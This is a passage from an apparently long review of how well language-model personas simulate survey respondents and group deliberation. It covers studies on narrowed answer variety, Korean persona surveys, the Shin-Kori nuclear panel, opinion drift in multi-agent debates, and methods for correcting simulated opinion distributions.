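| Reinforcement learning | −5 | +4 | −7 |
| Variety that remained | 34% | 38% | 93% |

Both versions lost more variety from training on example answers than from training on preference pairs. The reward formula can't explain this larger loss, because training on examples involves no rewards. The model learns to imitate the answers it sees, so if these are all alike, its own answers will be too. The examples for Think came from only two other language models. Instruct began as a copy of Think after this first stage. It then trained on examples from a wider range of sources and recovered some of the lost variety, so its figure of −38 is a net loss.

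Training on examples doesn't have to narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the effect depends on the model and the data, and that this training can bring variety closer to a target whether the output starts with too little or too much. For Instruct, the 7B model that also gave overly uniform answers in the Pew test, the preference pairs accounted for 23 of the 66 percentage points lost.

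Reinforcement learning alone preserved 93% of the variety, even though it used no penalty for diverging from the base model. Under the formula, a model trained without that penalty would always give the highest-scoring answer. The variety probably survived because most of the rewards were for things a program can check, such as a correct solution in mathematics, so no answer had much of an advantage on other tasks.

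Explanations that rely on human raters also fit the OLMo 3 preference pairs poorly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged another 125,000. People's preference for typical text, or a company's instructions to its raters, could have influenced these pairs only indirectly, through the models that wrote or judged the responses.

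However, a model can lose much of the variety in its text and still express opposing opinions. On questions about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning, but Karouzos and colleagues found that its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed. The Instruct version's answers did not, although the two models' output was almost equally repetitive. A simulated population needs varied opinions far more than varied text.

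## Korean surveys and a nuclear-power debate: what a wrong start does to a simulation

When simulated people discuss a question for several rounds, their opinions at the start can affect everything that follows. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, followed simulated Koreans from their first survey answers into group discussions. They then repeated the exercise with a question that a real citizens' panel had debated. (They are a different team from Jang, Kim and Lee, who tested GPT-4o's random draws.)

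### Eight policy questions

The 640 personas came from a public set of synthetic Korean profiles based on census data. Each had a sex, age, education level, region, occupation and written life story. Jang and colleagues took eight questions from two national surveys, one on the environment with 3,008 respondents and one on the low birth rate with 2,800. They reduced each question to two contrasting options and made every persona choose one.

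They also removed the persona in stages to see how much each layer of detail contributed. The table shows the percentage choosing the first option, with GPT-6 Sol as the model.

| First option, against the alternative | No persona | "Korean citizen" | Demographics | Full persona | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment, not growth | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 68 |
| Penalties, not voluntary efforts | 18 | 16 | 38 | 43 | 54 |
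| Adapt to climate change, not switch energy sources | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Renewable energy technology, not recycling | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Flexible work, not higher parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Childcare support, not a better curriculum | 100 | 98 | 90 | 79 | 58 |
| Tax breaks for families, not cash | 0 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 56 |
| Easier housing loans, not reserved homes | 49 | 50 | 97 | 98 | 53 |
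| Average gap from people (points) | 41 | 39 | 30 | 31 | |

Four demographic facts account for nearly all of the improvement, and the life story adds nothing on average. The effect of added detail varied widely between questions, though. On climate technology, extra detail took the simulated share from 100% to 12%, when the real share was 51%. On housing, the model was nearly right without a persona and 45 points off with one. Its near-even split without a persona may have been luck, because the researchers shuffled the two options, and a model that always picked the first one would also have chosen each about 50% of the time.

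With full personas, the six models missed the real shares by 23 to 31 points on average, compared with 9 points for a uniform guess.

The format of the questions doesn't explain this. The real respondents had ranked their first and second choices from longer lists, so Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Sol's personas the original questionnaire. On the seven questions they could compare, the gap was 31 points, compared with 29 when the personas had only two options. On housing, 99% of the personas put building dedicated homes among their top two choices, compared with 34% of people. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 left the average gap at 31 points. A set of American personas differed from Pew's results by 33 points.

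GPT-6 Sol's personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. When one group of real Koreans favoured an option more than another group did, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Many of the real differences are small enough to be sampling noise, but the model also failed on the 39 that exceeded five points, matching 14 and reversing 19. None of the other five models matched more than 51 of the 110. Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated group differences, which a researcher could in principle correct by shrinking them, but shrinking doesn't fix a difference that points the wrong way.

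Personas in the same demographic group gave answers that were far too similar. On three questions with eight or nine options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 4% to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6 Sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time, even though each had its own life story. With GPT-4.1 mini, the rate reached 93% on one question.

### Debates that end where the model would have gone anyway

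Jang and colleagues then divided the personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole transcript and spoke once. After each round, the agents privately answered the original question again. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6 Sol's agents changed sides. On six of the seven questions with enough disagreement to form such groups, the even split became a clear majority.

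Most of this shift also occurred in a control called the sealed monologue, where the same agents made the same number of statements but saw only their own. On the environment versus growth, for example, an average of 5.7 of the six agents ended up favouring the environment in both versions. For five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per room, too small to matter. In a second control, agents answered the question again without making any statements. About 16% of their answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. So the shift came mainly from the agents' own statements rather than from persuasion by others. Other agents did have some effect in individual rooms, mostly on penalties versus voluntary efforts, the one question that had divided the personas to begin with.

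The starting opinions made little difference either. Rooms that began unanimous for one option, unanimous for the other or evenly divided ended close together on six of the seven questions. Some finished with a majority for a view that nobody in the room had held at the start. On five of the seven questions, real public opinion fell outside the range of the rooms' final results.

Jang and colleagues stopped nearly all of this movement by adding one line to the prompt that reminded each agent, before its first statement, which side it supported. The share of GPT-6 Sol's agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero, and in the other models it fell to between 1% and 15%. When they then removed each agent's own statements from the transcript before asking for its opinion, much of the movement returned. In a smaller test, removing an ally's statements instead had no effect. The agents apparently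 stay consistent with what they have already written, whichever side it supports.

None of this is visible in the transcripts. Two other language models graded the debates on standard measures of good deliberation, such as giving reasons and responding to others. Debates where nobody changed their mind scored at least as well as those where someone did on every measure except appeals to the common good.

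### The Shin-Kori panel

In 2017 the South Korean government asked a citizens' panel whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), the organisers interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and invited 500 of them to take part. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, records that 478 came to the first meeting. They received a 70-page sourcebook with chapters by both sides, and 471 voted after a three-day session in October. Jung (2017) reported in *The Korea Times* that 59.5% voted for completing the reactors and 40.5% voted against.

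Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of respondents to the first phone survey, chosen so that the group matched the panel's initial opinions, sexes and ages. Each agent's persona included the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their answer. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and then debated in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming construction as a percentage of those who took a side.

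| | Start | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate, real first answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 | 52 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 | 53 |

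The starting figures ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude Haiku's was statistically compatible with the panel's 57%. The models were much better here at identifying which groups were more supportive, getting 17 to 21 of the 21 sizeable differences right. This may be because the personas now included party, which was also the main reason most of the successful American simulations worked. But the estimates of support within each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

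After the debate, all six simulated panels had a majority for halting construction. Support for continuing it ranged from 31% to 49%, a much narrower spread than before the debate. Among Qwen's agents, support began 32 points above the real panel and ended 16 points below it. If the models had simply carried their first error through the debate, Qwen's agents would have backed the reactors by a large majority.

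The real panel's share barely changed, even though the proportion of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from 28% to 39%. When Jang and colleagues offered the agents an undecided option, between 11% and 67% took it at the start, depending on the model. A simulation that starts with 11% undecided has very few agents to represent the people whose decisions settled the real vote.

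The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models got two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had a book, lectures, question sessions and a month to think. Real people who read only those summaries might have turned against the reactors too. Support fell in five of the six models after they were given the summaries, so the wording could explain part of the final result.

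### What the controls rule out

The sealed monologue, in which agents heard no one else, rules out persuasion by other agents as the main reason for the wrong result. The agents finished within 9 points of where the debates had ended, and a majority of each model's agents still favored halting.

In another version, the researchers told each agent which side the real person had taken in the first survey. The final shares moved closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%, mostly because agents simply took the side they were given. Between 30% and 49% of the agents given a side had chosen the other one after reading the summaries, and 88% to 100% of those ended on the side they were given.

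Agents for people who had been undecided were given no side, so the model chose their answers. In GPT-6 Sol's final result, 51% of agents chose to resume construction. By a rough calculation, agents that had been given a side account for about 37 of those points, assuming they all kept to it. The other 15 points or so came from the 36% of agents given no side, so about 41% of that group chose to resume. In the real panel, as undecided people made up their minds, 63% of the net gain went to resuming. The surveys don't track individuals, so the 41% and 63% aren't strictly comparable, but the model's undecided agents seem to have moved in the wrong direction.

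A program that repeated everybody's first answer would have predicted 57% for the final vote. No model came as close under any condition.

The last control tested whether memory of the real outcome explained the models' answers. All six models could state that the real panel had recommended resuming, so the researchers gave the plant and the nearby places fictional or vague names. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel, and three moved further away. Knowledge of the outcome therefore doesn't explain the majorities for halting, which is unsurprising because the panel recommended the opposite. Under the fictional name, initial support for resuming fell in five of the six models, from 70% to 43% in GPT-6 Luna. Some memory of the result may have been raising that support. A model may still have recognised the case, because the summaries contained the same construction costs and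 earthquakes.

Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current position and changed only its label. When the argument was labeled as the agent's own from its last turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. When it was labeled as another participant's, only 10% to 57% switched, fewer than with no label. This is close to the opposite of what one would want from a method meant to simulate people listening to each other.

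### Earlier signs of the same drift

Researchers noticed early on that simulated debates tend to drift towards particular opinions. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ten GPT-3.5 agents exchanged tweets about claims known to be true or false. In one run, all ten began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, which counts as +2 on a scale from −2 to +2, and ended at an average of −1.3. The shift towards the truth was smaller when the claim was true. Agents who all began by strongly denying that warming is real moved only from −2 to −1.2. Agents who answered repeatedly without talking to anyone also drifted towards the truth.

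Models can shift the political opinions of the people they simulate, as well as correct their factual errors. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) simulated debates between Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. To measure the model's default position, they added an agent described only as "You are an American". The partisans moved towards this agent's position, even in debates it didn't take part in. Simulated Republicans who talked only to other Republicans became more moderate, whereas real Labour and Conservative supporters in an English experiment became more polarised when they talked with people from their own party.

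Taubenfeld and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the model itself causes the drift. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a Republican, then reran the debates with the original personas. The default agent's rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 out of 10 to between 0.4 and 5.1, depending on the training. The agents with partisan personas shifted in the same direction. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) trained the model on strongly opinionated statements, and this also changed the opinion on which two-agent conversations converged.

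The opinion that a group of agents drifts towards depends on the topic. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) started groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with a large majority for or against bitcoin or veganism. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that began in favour could turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval. Neither question has a correct answer that could explain the drift.

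In the Korean debates, the agents moved towards the answer that the model tends to give when it plays a persona, which can be the opposite of its answer as an assistant. Without a persona, GPT-6 Sol always preferred renewable energy technology to recycling. Only 12% of its full personas did, and groups that began evenly divided on that question ended with an average of 1.5 of six agents in favour of renewable energy technology. The tendency that distorts the first survey therefore also affects every later round.

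### Two errors in an averaging model

A wrong start and a continuing pull can produce the same wrong percentage at the end, but they behave differently along the way. DeGroot's model, a standard description of how opinions spread through a group, makes the difference easy to see. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them:

new opinion of a person = Σ (weight given to each neighbour) × (that neighbour's current opinion)

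Each person's weights add up to 1, and a person can count as their own neighbour. If everyone has the same overall influence, people's opinions move closer together but the group's average never changes, so an average that starts 32 points too high stays that way.

A pull adds a term that has nothing to do with the neighbours. If each opinion moves a fraction k of the way towards a fixed point b in every round, the group's average follows

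average after t rounds = b + (1 − k)^t × (starting average − b)

Suppose average support for a policy among real people is 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, and discussion doesn't change it. One simulation starts at 57 and another at 89. The table shows each simulation with and without a pull of k = 0.25 towards 40.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right start, averaging only | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
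| Wrong start, averaging only | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Right start, with a pull | 57 | 53 | 47 | 41 |
| Wrong start, with a pull | 89 | 77 | 61 | 43 |

Correcting the start corrects everything when there is only averaging, but with a pull it helps for only a few rounds. After ten rounds, the two simulations are only 2 points apart, and both are far from the real 57. Around the third round, the simulation with the worse start is closer to the real figure because it is passing near 57 as it falls.

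The size of the pull in this example is realistic. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, then fitted several versions of the averaging model to the results. For three families of open models, they estimated a pull of between 0.17 and 0.37 per time step, while the weight on an agent's starting opinion was never above 0.04. Including the pull helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, and reduced the error in the predicted average by up to 88%. Another program inferred each opinion from the wording of a post, so the estimate could also include quirks of the scoring, and Probine and colleagues caution against reading it as purely a trait of the model.

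Their prompts kept reminding the agents of their starting positions, yet the opinions drifted anyway. This seems to contradict the Korean debates, where one reminder stopped nearly all movement. The different ways of measuring opinion may explain this. An agent can soften its tone a good deal without switching sides, and that change would show up in scores of its posts but not in a choice between two options.

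The simplest way to tell the two errors apart is to give the same agents different starting opinions. Yazici and colleagues did this on a large scale and compared the final opinions with those that DeGroot's model predicts from the starting ones. The predictions were typically off by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the predictions were right 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. But disagreement shrank at almost exactly the speed that the theory predicts from the shape of the network, so the agents converged much as DeGroot's model predicts, but on different opinions.

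A second test is whether opinions move outside their starting range, which averaging alone can't cause. If everyone starts between 40 and 70, averaging can never take anyone to 75. The unanimous Korean rooms that ended with a majority for the opposite view broke this limit. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found the same in medical diagnosis, where groups of three agents often became more confident in the correct disease than any member had been at first. They explained this by giving each agent a hidden anchor, a fixed belief that keeps pulling its opinion back. Adding the anchor clearly improved predictions of new discussions for Llama 3.1 70B, made little difference for Qwen3 32B, and gave worse predictions than plain averaging for gpt-oss-20b. Diagnosis has right answers, so the results may not carry over to politics, but they suggest that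 researchers have to measure the anchor's pull for each model rather than assume it.

In the British experiment, most models did well on average once they knew people's real stances, but a pull of 0.25 hardly shows after a single step, and stating a stance can by itself keep agents' opinions from shifting. Over many rounds, a constant pull would produce the simulation drift that Pohl and colleagues predicted, even if the updates never became less accurate.

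### Do simulated people follow the crowd?

Other agents can also distort a simulation. In the misinformation experiment by Proma and colleagues, participants and their simulated copies saw how other people had rated a statement and could then change their own rating. The researchers measured social influence as the correlation between how far the others' average was above or below the person's first rating and how far the person then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B. The exception was Qwen3 4B, at about zero. People also changed their ratings less than the models did.

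The correlation measures more than conformity, though. The first rating is subtracted in both quantities, so a careless first rating moves both in the same direction. Someone who gives a 0 by mistake and corrects it to 2 will seem to have followed a group that averages 2, even if they never looked at the group's ratings. Simulated first ratings are often wrong, and the researchers had raised the temperature to make them more varied, so some of the apparent conformity may be correction of this kind. Researchers could measure how much by having the models rate each statement twice without seeing anyone else's rating.

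Studies with that kind of control disagree about how much other agents matter. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 25 agents for ten rounds on three small open models. They paired each run with one in which the same agents saw only their own text. The agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions even on their own, and the groups lost more in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side, rather than meeting in the middle.

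Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that discussion with other agents can change an agent's opinion, but that this depends on the model. They gave ten agents strongly committed personas, half for electric-car subsidies and half against. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its own side for 20 rounds in all five models tested. With discussion, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the other side, while GPT-4.1's agents stayed in two separate camps. The Korean debates were shorter and had smaller groups, and most of their agents had no strong commitment written into the persona, so the model's own tendency could influence their opinions more.

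### Polarisation and campaigns

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether discussion brings two parties together. The real parties stand at 72 and 42, and discussion doesn't change the 30-point gap between them. In the simulation, a pull of 0.25 shrinks every difference between agents by a quarter each round, so the gap falls to 13 points after three rounds and 2 after ten. The researcher would conclude that discussion reduces political divisions, although the agents would have converged just as much without it.

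A wrong start can hide this. If the simulation begins by doubling the real gap of 30 points to 60, as some post-trained models do, the pull brings it down to 25 after three rounds. That is close enough to 30 that it would look like a successful validation.

Researchers can also get nearly any degree of polarisation by changing the instructions. Chuang and colleagues told their agents to believe only information that supported their existing beliefs, and for false claims the final standard deviation of opinions roughly doubled, from 0.60 to 1.24. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents labels for opposing groups. GPT-4.1's population became more divided than at the start, while the other models' populations stayed about as divided or moved closer together. Without such instructions or labels, no population that began neutral split. When agents polarise after being told to be stubborn,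 the result is mostly evidence that the model follows instructions.

The error in a campaign's measured effect depends on what the result is compared with. In the earlier population, average support starts at 57 and is pulled towards 40. Suppose a campaign shifts opinions by 5 points before three rounds of discussion. A campaign against the policy leaves support at 45, so it appears to have lowered support by 12 points. An equally effective campaign in favour leaves support at 49, so it appears to have backfired by 8. Comparing each result with a run of the same population without a campaign, which ends at 47, removes most of this error, but the measured effect is still only 2 points instead of 5 because the pull has erased the rest.

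With averaging alone, that comparison would recover the full 5 points even from a wrong start, because the error is the same in both runs. But this works only if the campaign moves everybody equally. If it instead wins over a quarter of the undecided, it would move 9% of the population in the real Shin-Kori panel, where 36% were undecided. It would move 3% of GPT-6 Sol's agents, of whom 11% were undecided at first, and 17% of GPT-6 Luna's, of whom 67% were. Seeding the agents with real opinions would fix this error, but the pull would remain. A researcher can measure how strong the pull is by running the agents once without any discussion and once from the opposite starting opinions, before adding the campaign to the simulation.

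## Attempts to repair the starting distribution

If simulated people start with the wrong opinions because the model has too little information about them, a fuller description should help. If post-training has narrowed the model's answers, retraining it on real survey results should help more. A repair therefore also tests the explanation behind it, as long as it changes only one thing. Adding detail to the personas is the most obvious repair, but it often changes more than one thing because a language model makes up the detail.

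### Personas written by a model

Census tables include age, sex, race and state, but not politics, hobbies or temperament. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model invents the rest. They used six open models to produce about a million personas at four levels of detail. The least detailed personas contained only census facts. At the second level, a model chose an income, education and occupation from fixed categories. At the third it added politics and leisure interests, and at the fourth it wrote a free-form description of the person.

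When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and voted as them in the 2024 presidential election, the census-only personas came closest to the real result. More invented detail moved the vote towards the Democrats, until they won every state. The simulated elections of 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, although the real results were presumably in the training text. Outside politics, more detailed personas were more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap ordinary one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so they couldn't measure the size of the error.

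They suspect that the drift comes from the personas' tone. The longer descriptions were more positive, with many words like "proud" and "community" and hardly any mention of hardship. But the evidence is thin, because tone and votes changed together over only four levels. A simpler explanation is that the models invented too many Democrats, since from the third level on they chose each persona's politics themselves. Argyle and colleagues kept the mix of people correct by copying real survey participants, a safeguard that invented personas lack. Comparing the invented party affiliations with real ones would show how much of the drift comes from this.

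In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), the simulated voters were too Democratic in all nine states tested, and again the error could come from the personas or from the simulated voting. Not all models lean left, however. Li and colleagues found that one model, Yi-34B, leaned clearly to the right.

### Five hundred real answers per person

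Using details from real people avoids this problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) worked with Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They gave GPT-4.1 all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, and had it take part in 19 new studies as that person. The studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation. The real people took part too, so their responses could be compared with the model's on 164 outcomes.

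| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so even random answers score well. The hundreds of extra answers didn't significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone, but they did help the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

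The starting distribution was still wrong in its centre and its spread. The twins' average was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human one. Peng and colleagues equate that gap with the error of a random sample of about ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some of this shortfall in variation is unavoidable if the twins give best guesses. If the available information correlates with people's answers at 0.2, the guesses with the smallest squared error vary a fifth as much as the answers.

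Best guessing can't explain why the twins' errors leaned in particular directions. Their answers showed more trust in other people, more acceptance of algorithmic hiring and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare than those of their human counterparts. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to give it. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original 500 questions. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

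Park and colleagues got more encouraging results from digital twins built from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The twins predicted participants' General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues object that the interviews may have covered many of the same topics as the survey. Park and colleagues also reported a high correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin that based its answers only on how popular each statement is would score well on that measure, even if it couldn't distinguish one person from another.

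Other answers helped more in the European financial survey described earlier than they did with the twins, and overlap between the profile and the test may also explain why. Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question from the profile, while the twins had to answer questions on new subjects.

### One real opinion and the beliefs around it

If relevance matters more than volume, one well-chosen opinion could be worth more than hundreds of personality questions. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this idea with a belief network, a map of which opinions tend to go together. (Chuang also led the earlier experiment with tweets about global warming.)

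The network came from a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements, on topics from ghosts to gun laws, from "certainly false" to "certainly true". The first step is to calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of statements correlate. With 64 statements there are 2,016 pairs. The second step, factor analysis, looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could produce these correlations. Each statement gets a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the two are linked. When the factors are independent of each other, the network implies that

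correlation between two statements = Σ (first statement's loading on a factor) × (second statement's loading on it)

If two statements about ghosts have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor and zero on the others, they should therefore correlate at 0.56. If a statement about ghosts and one about taxes share no factor, they should be uncorrelated. Nine factors accounted for 72% of the variance. One linked 12 supernatural beliefs, and another linked six issues that divide the American parties.

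Chuang and colleagues chose the statement with the highest loading on each factor and told the model how the real person had rated it. The model then rated the other 55 statements as that person. The table shows the average error in these ratings, which used a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero.

| Information in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
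| None | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Demographics and an unrelated opinion | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Demographics and a related opinion | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| The same, plus the answer itself | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 1.06 |

Adding only demographics to the prompt slightly increased the error for two models and slightly reduced it for the other two. Adding one related opinion reduced the error by 13% to 21%. An unrelated opinion brought almost no improvement and made Llama worse, so the benefit depended on the opinion being related. These models had apparently learned which beliefs go together and lacked only information about a particular person's views.

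The benefit was largest for the supernatural beliefs, where ChatGPT's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26. Its error fell only from 1.41 to 1.34 on the partisan issues, probably because the demographics already included political leaning.

Most of the error remained, probably because beliefs in the network only partly predict one another. A correlation of 0.56 between two beliefs means that one explains only 31% of the variation in the other (0.56²). In the British experiment, most models got the average right when given people's real stance on the topic. When nobody has asked people about that topic, a related opinion is a much weaker substitute for their stance. Seeding also depends on the model keeping the opinion it is given, and Llama's answers were off by about a point even when the prompt contained the correct answer.

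### Training on shares instead of right answers

Fine-tuning, which changes the model rather than the prompt, usually teaches one correct answer to each question. That is the wrong target for a population, because its members give different answers. Suppose 60% of a group choose A, 30% B and 10% C. If the training text gives only the most common answer, the penalty is −ln(the model's probability of A). The penalty is 0.51 for a model that predicts the true shares and 0.11 for one that predicts 90/5/5, so training pushes the model to exaggerate the majority.

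The repair is to train the model to match the whole human distribution, using its KL divergence from that distribution as the penalty. Predicting the true shares then gives a penalty of zero, and predicting 90/5/5 gives a penalty of 0.36. Training on individual answers has the same effect if each answer appears in proportion to how often people gave it.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned language models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and the answers of American groups defined by traits such as region, income and ideology. They tested the models on other Pew surveys and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance over 22 groups.

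| | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Two samples of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The small model with fine-tuning clearly beat the model ten times its size without it. Fine-tuning the larger model removed 41% of the avoidable error on the Pew questions and 50% on the General Social Survey, where avoidable error is the error beyond the distance between two human samples. Suh and colleagues report that the improvement also extended to groups absent from the training data. The best distances were still about three times the distance between two human samples.

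A model that predicts answer shares better after training may have learned what Americans think, or only that people disagree. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models, including the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries. They also repeated each test with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. The scores below are 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

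| | New countries, familiar questions | Familiar countries, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompt only | 0.781 | 0.749 |
| Base model, fine-tuned | 0.877 | 0.770 |
| Post-trained model, prompt only | 0.657 | 0.585 |
| Post-trained model, fine-tuned | 0.890 | 0.777 |
| Post-trained model, fine-tuned, wrong country | 0.833 | 0.756 |

Before fine-tuning, the post-trained version was much further from the human answers than the base version, but afterward the two were almost equal. On new questions, the post-trained model improved by 0.19 and the base model by only 0.02. So on those questions, fine-tuning seems mostly to have reversed an effect of post-training and to have taught the model little about opinions on new subjects. This supports the view that post-training is a cause of the narrow starting distributions. However, the base model's good starting score may come from nearly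 even token probabilities.

The fine-tuned model also kept 89% of its gain on new questions when the prompt named the wrong country, so it had mainly learned what survey answers look like in general. New countries were easier than new questions because the model had already seen how 46 other populations answered the same questions. Cao and colleagues found that every model's predictions differed too little from country to country, with or without fine-tuning.

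### Answers that belong to the same person

Drawing each answer separately from these predicted shares would still give simulated people contradictory answers to related questions. To solve this, Huang, Li and Shao (2026), a different team from the one behind *HouseholdBench*, fine-tuned two models in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*. The first learns how often people choose each answer. The second learns from complete questionnaires and generates 16 candidate filled-in questionnaires per person, basing each answer on the person's previous ones. The researchers then reweight whole questionnaires until the share of each answer matches the first model's estimate.

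For example, suppose 50% of the second model's candidates are both satisfied and happy, 30% are neither, and 10% are in each of the two mixed combinations. Then 60% are satisfied and 60% are happy, but the first model puts both shares at 50%. Reweighting to match the first model's shares produces about 40% both, 40% neither and 10% in each mixed combination. Most people are still consistent, whereas independent draws would have put 25% in each of the four combinations.

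Huang and colleagues tested the method on the values questions of the European Social Survey. These are the errors of Qwen3.5-9B on new questions in new countries, with lower figures better:

| | Shares for each question | Combinations of answers | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuned on separate questions | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned on questions in sequence | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
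| Both models combined | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related questions, and it is close to zero when their answers are unrelated. Training on separate questions halved the error in the answer shares but left alpha far too low or too high. The combined method corrected most of the error in alpha without making the shares less accurate. With only 1,000 real questionnaires, its error in alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on separate questions.

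However, the reweighting matches the first model's topline estimates rather than real results, so any error in those estimates carries over to the finished population. The test also covered only questionnaire answers, and nobody has yet shown that respondents made this way would keep their opinions through several rounds of discussion.

### Correcting an average with a few interviews

If a researcher can afford some real interviews, statistics offers a more dependable repair. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call it statistical calibration. The researcher simulates a large population, interviews a small random sample of real people and simulates those same people as well. The simplest version is

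corrected average = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer) among the people interviewed

Say that 70% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Among 200 real people, 55% support it, but the model predicted 68% for the same 200. The average difference is −13 points, so the corrected estimate is 57%.

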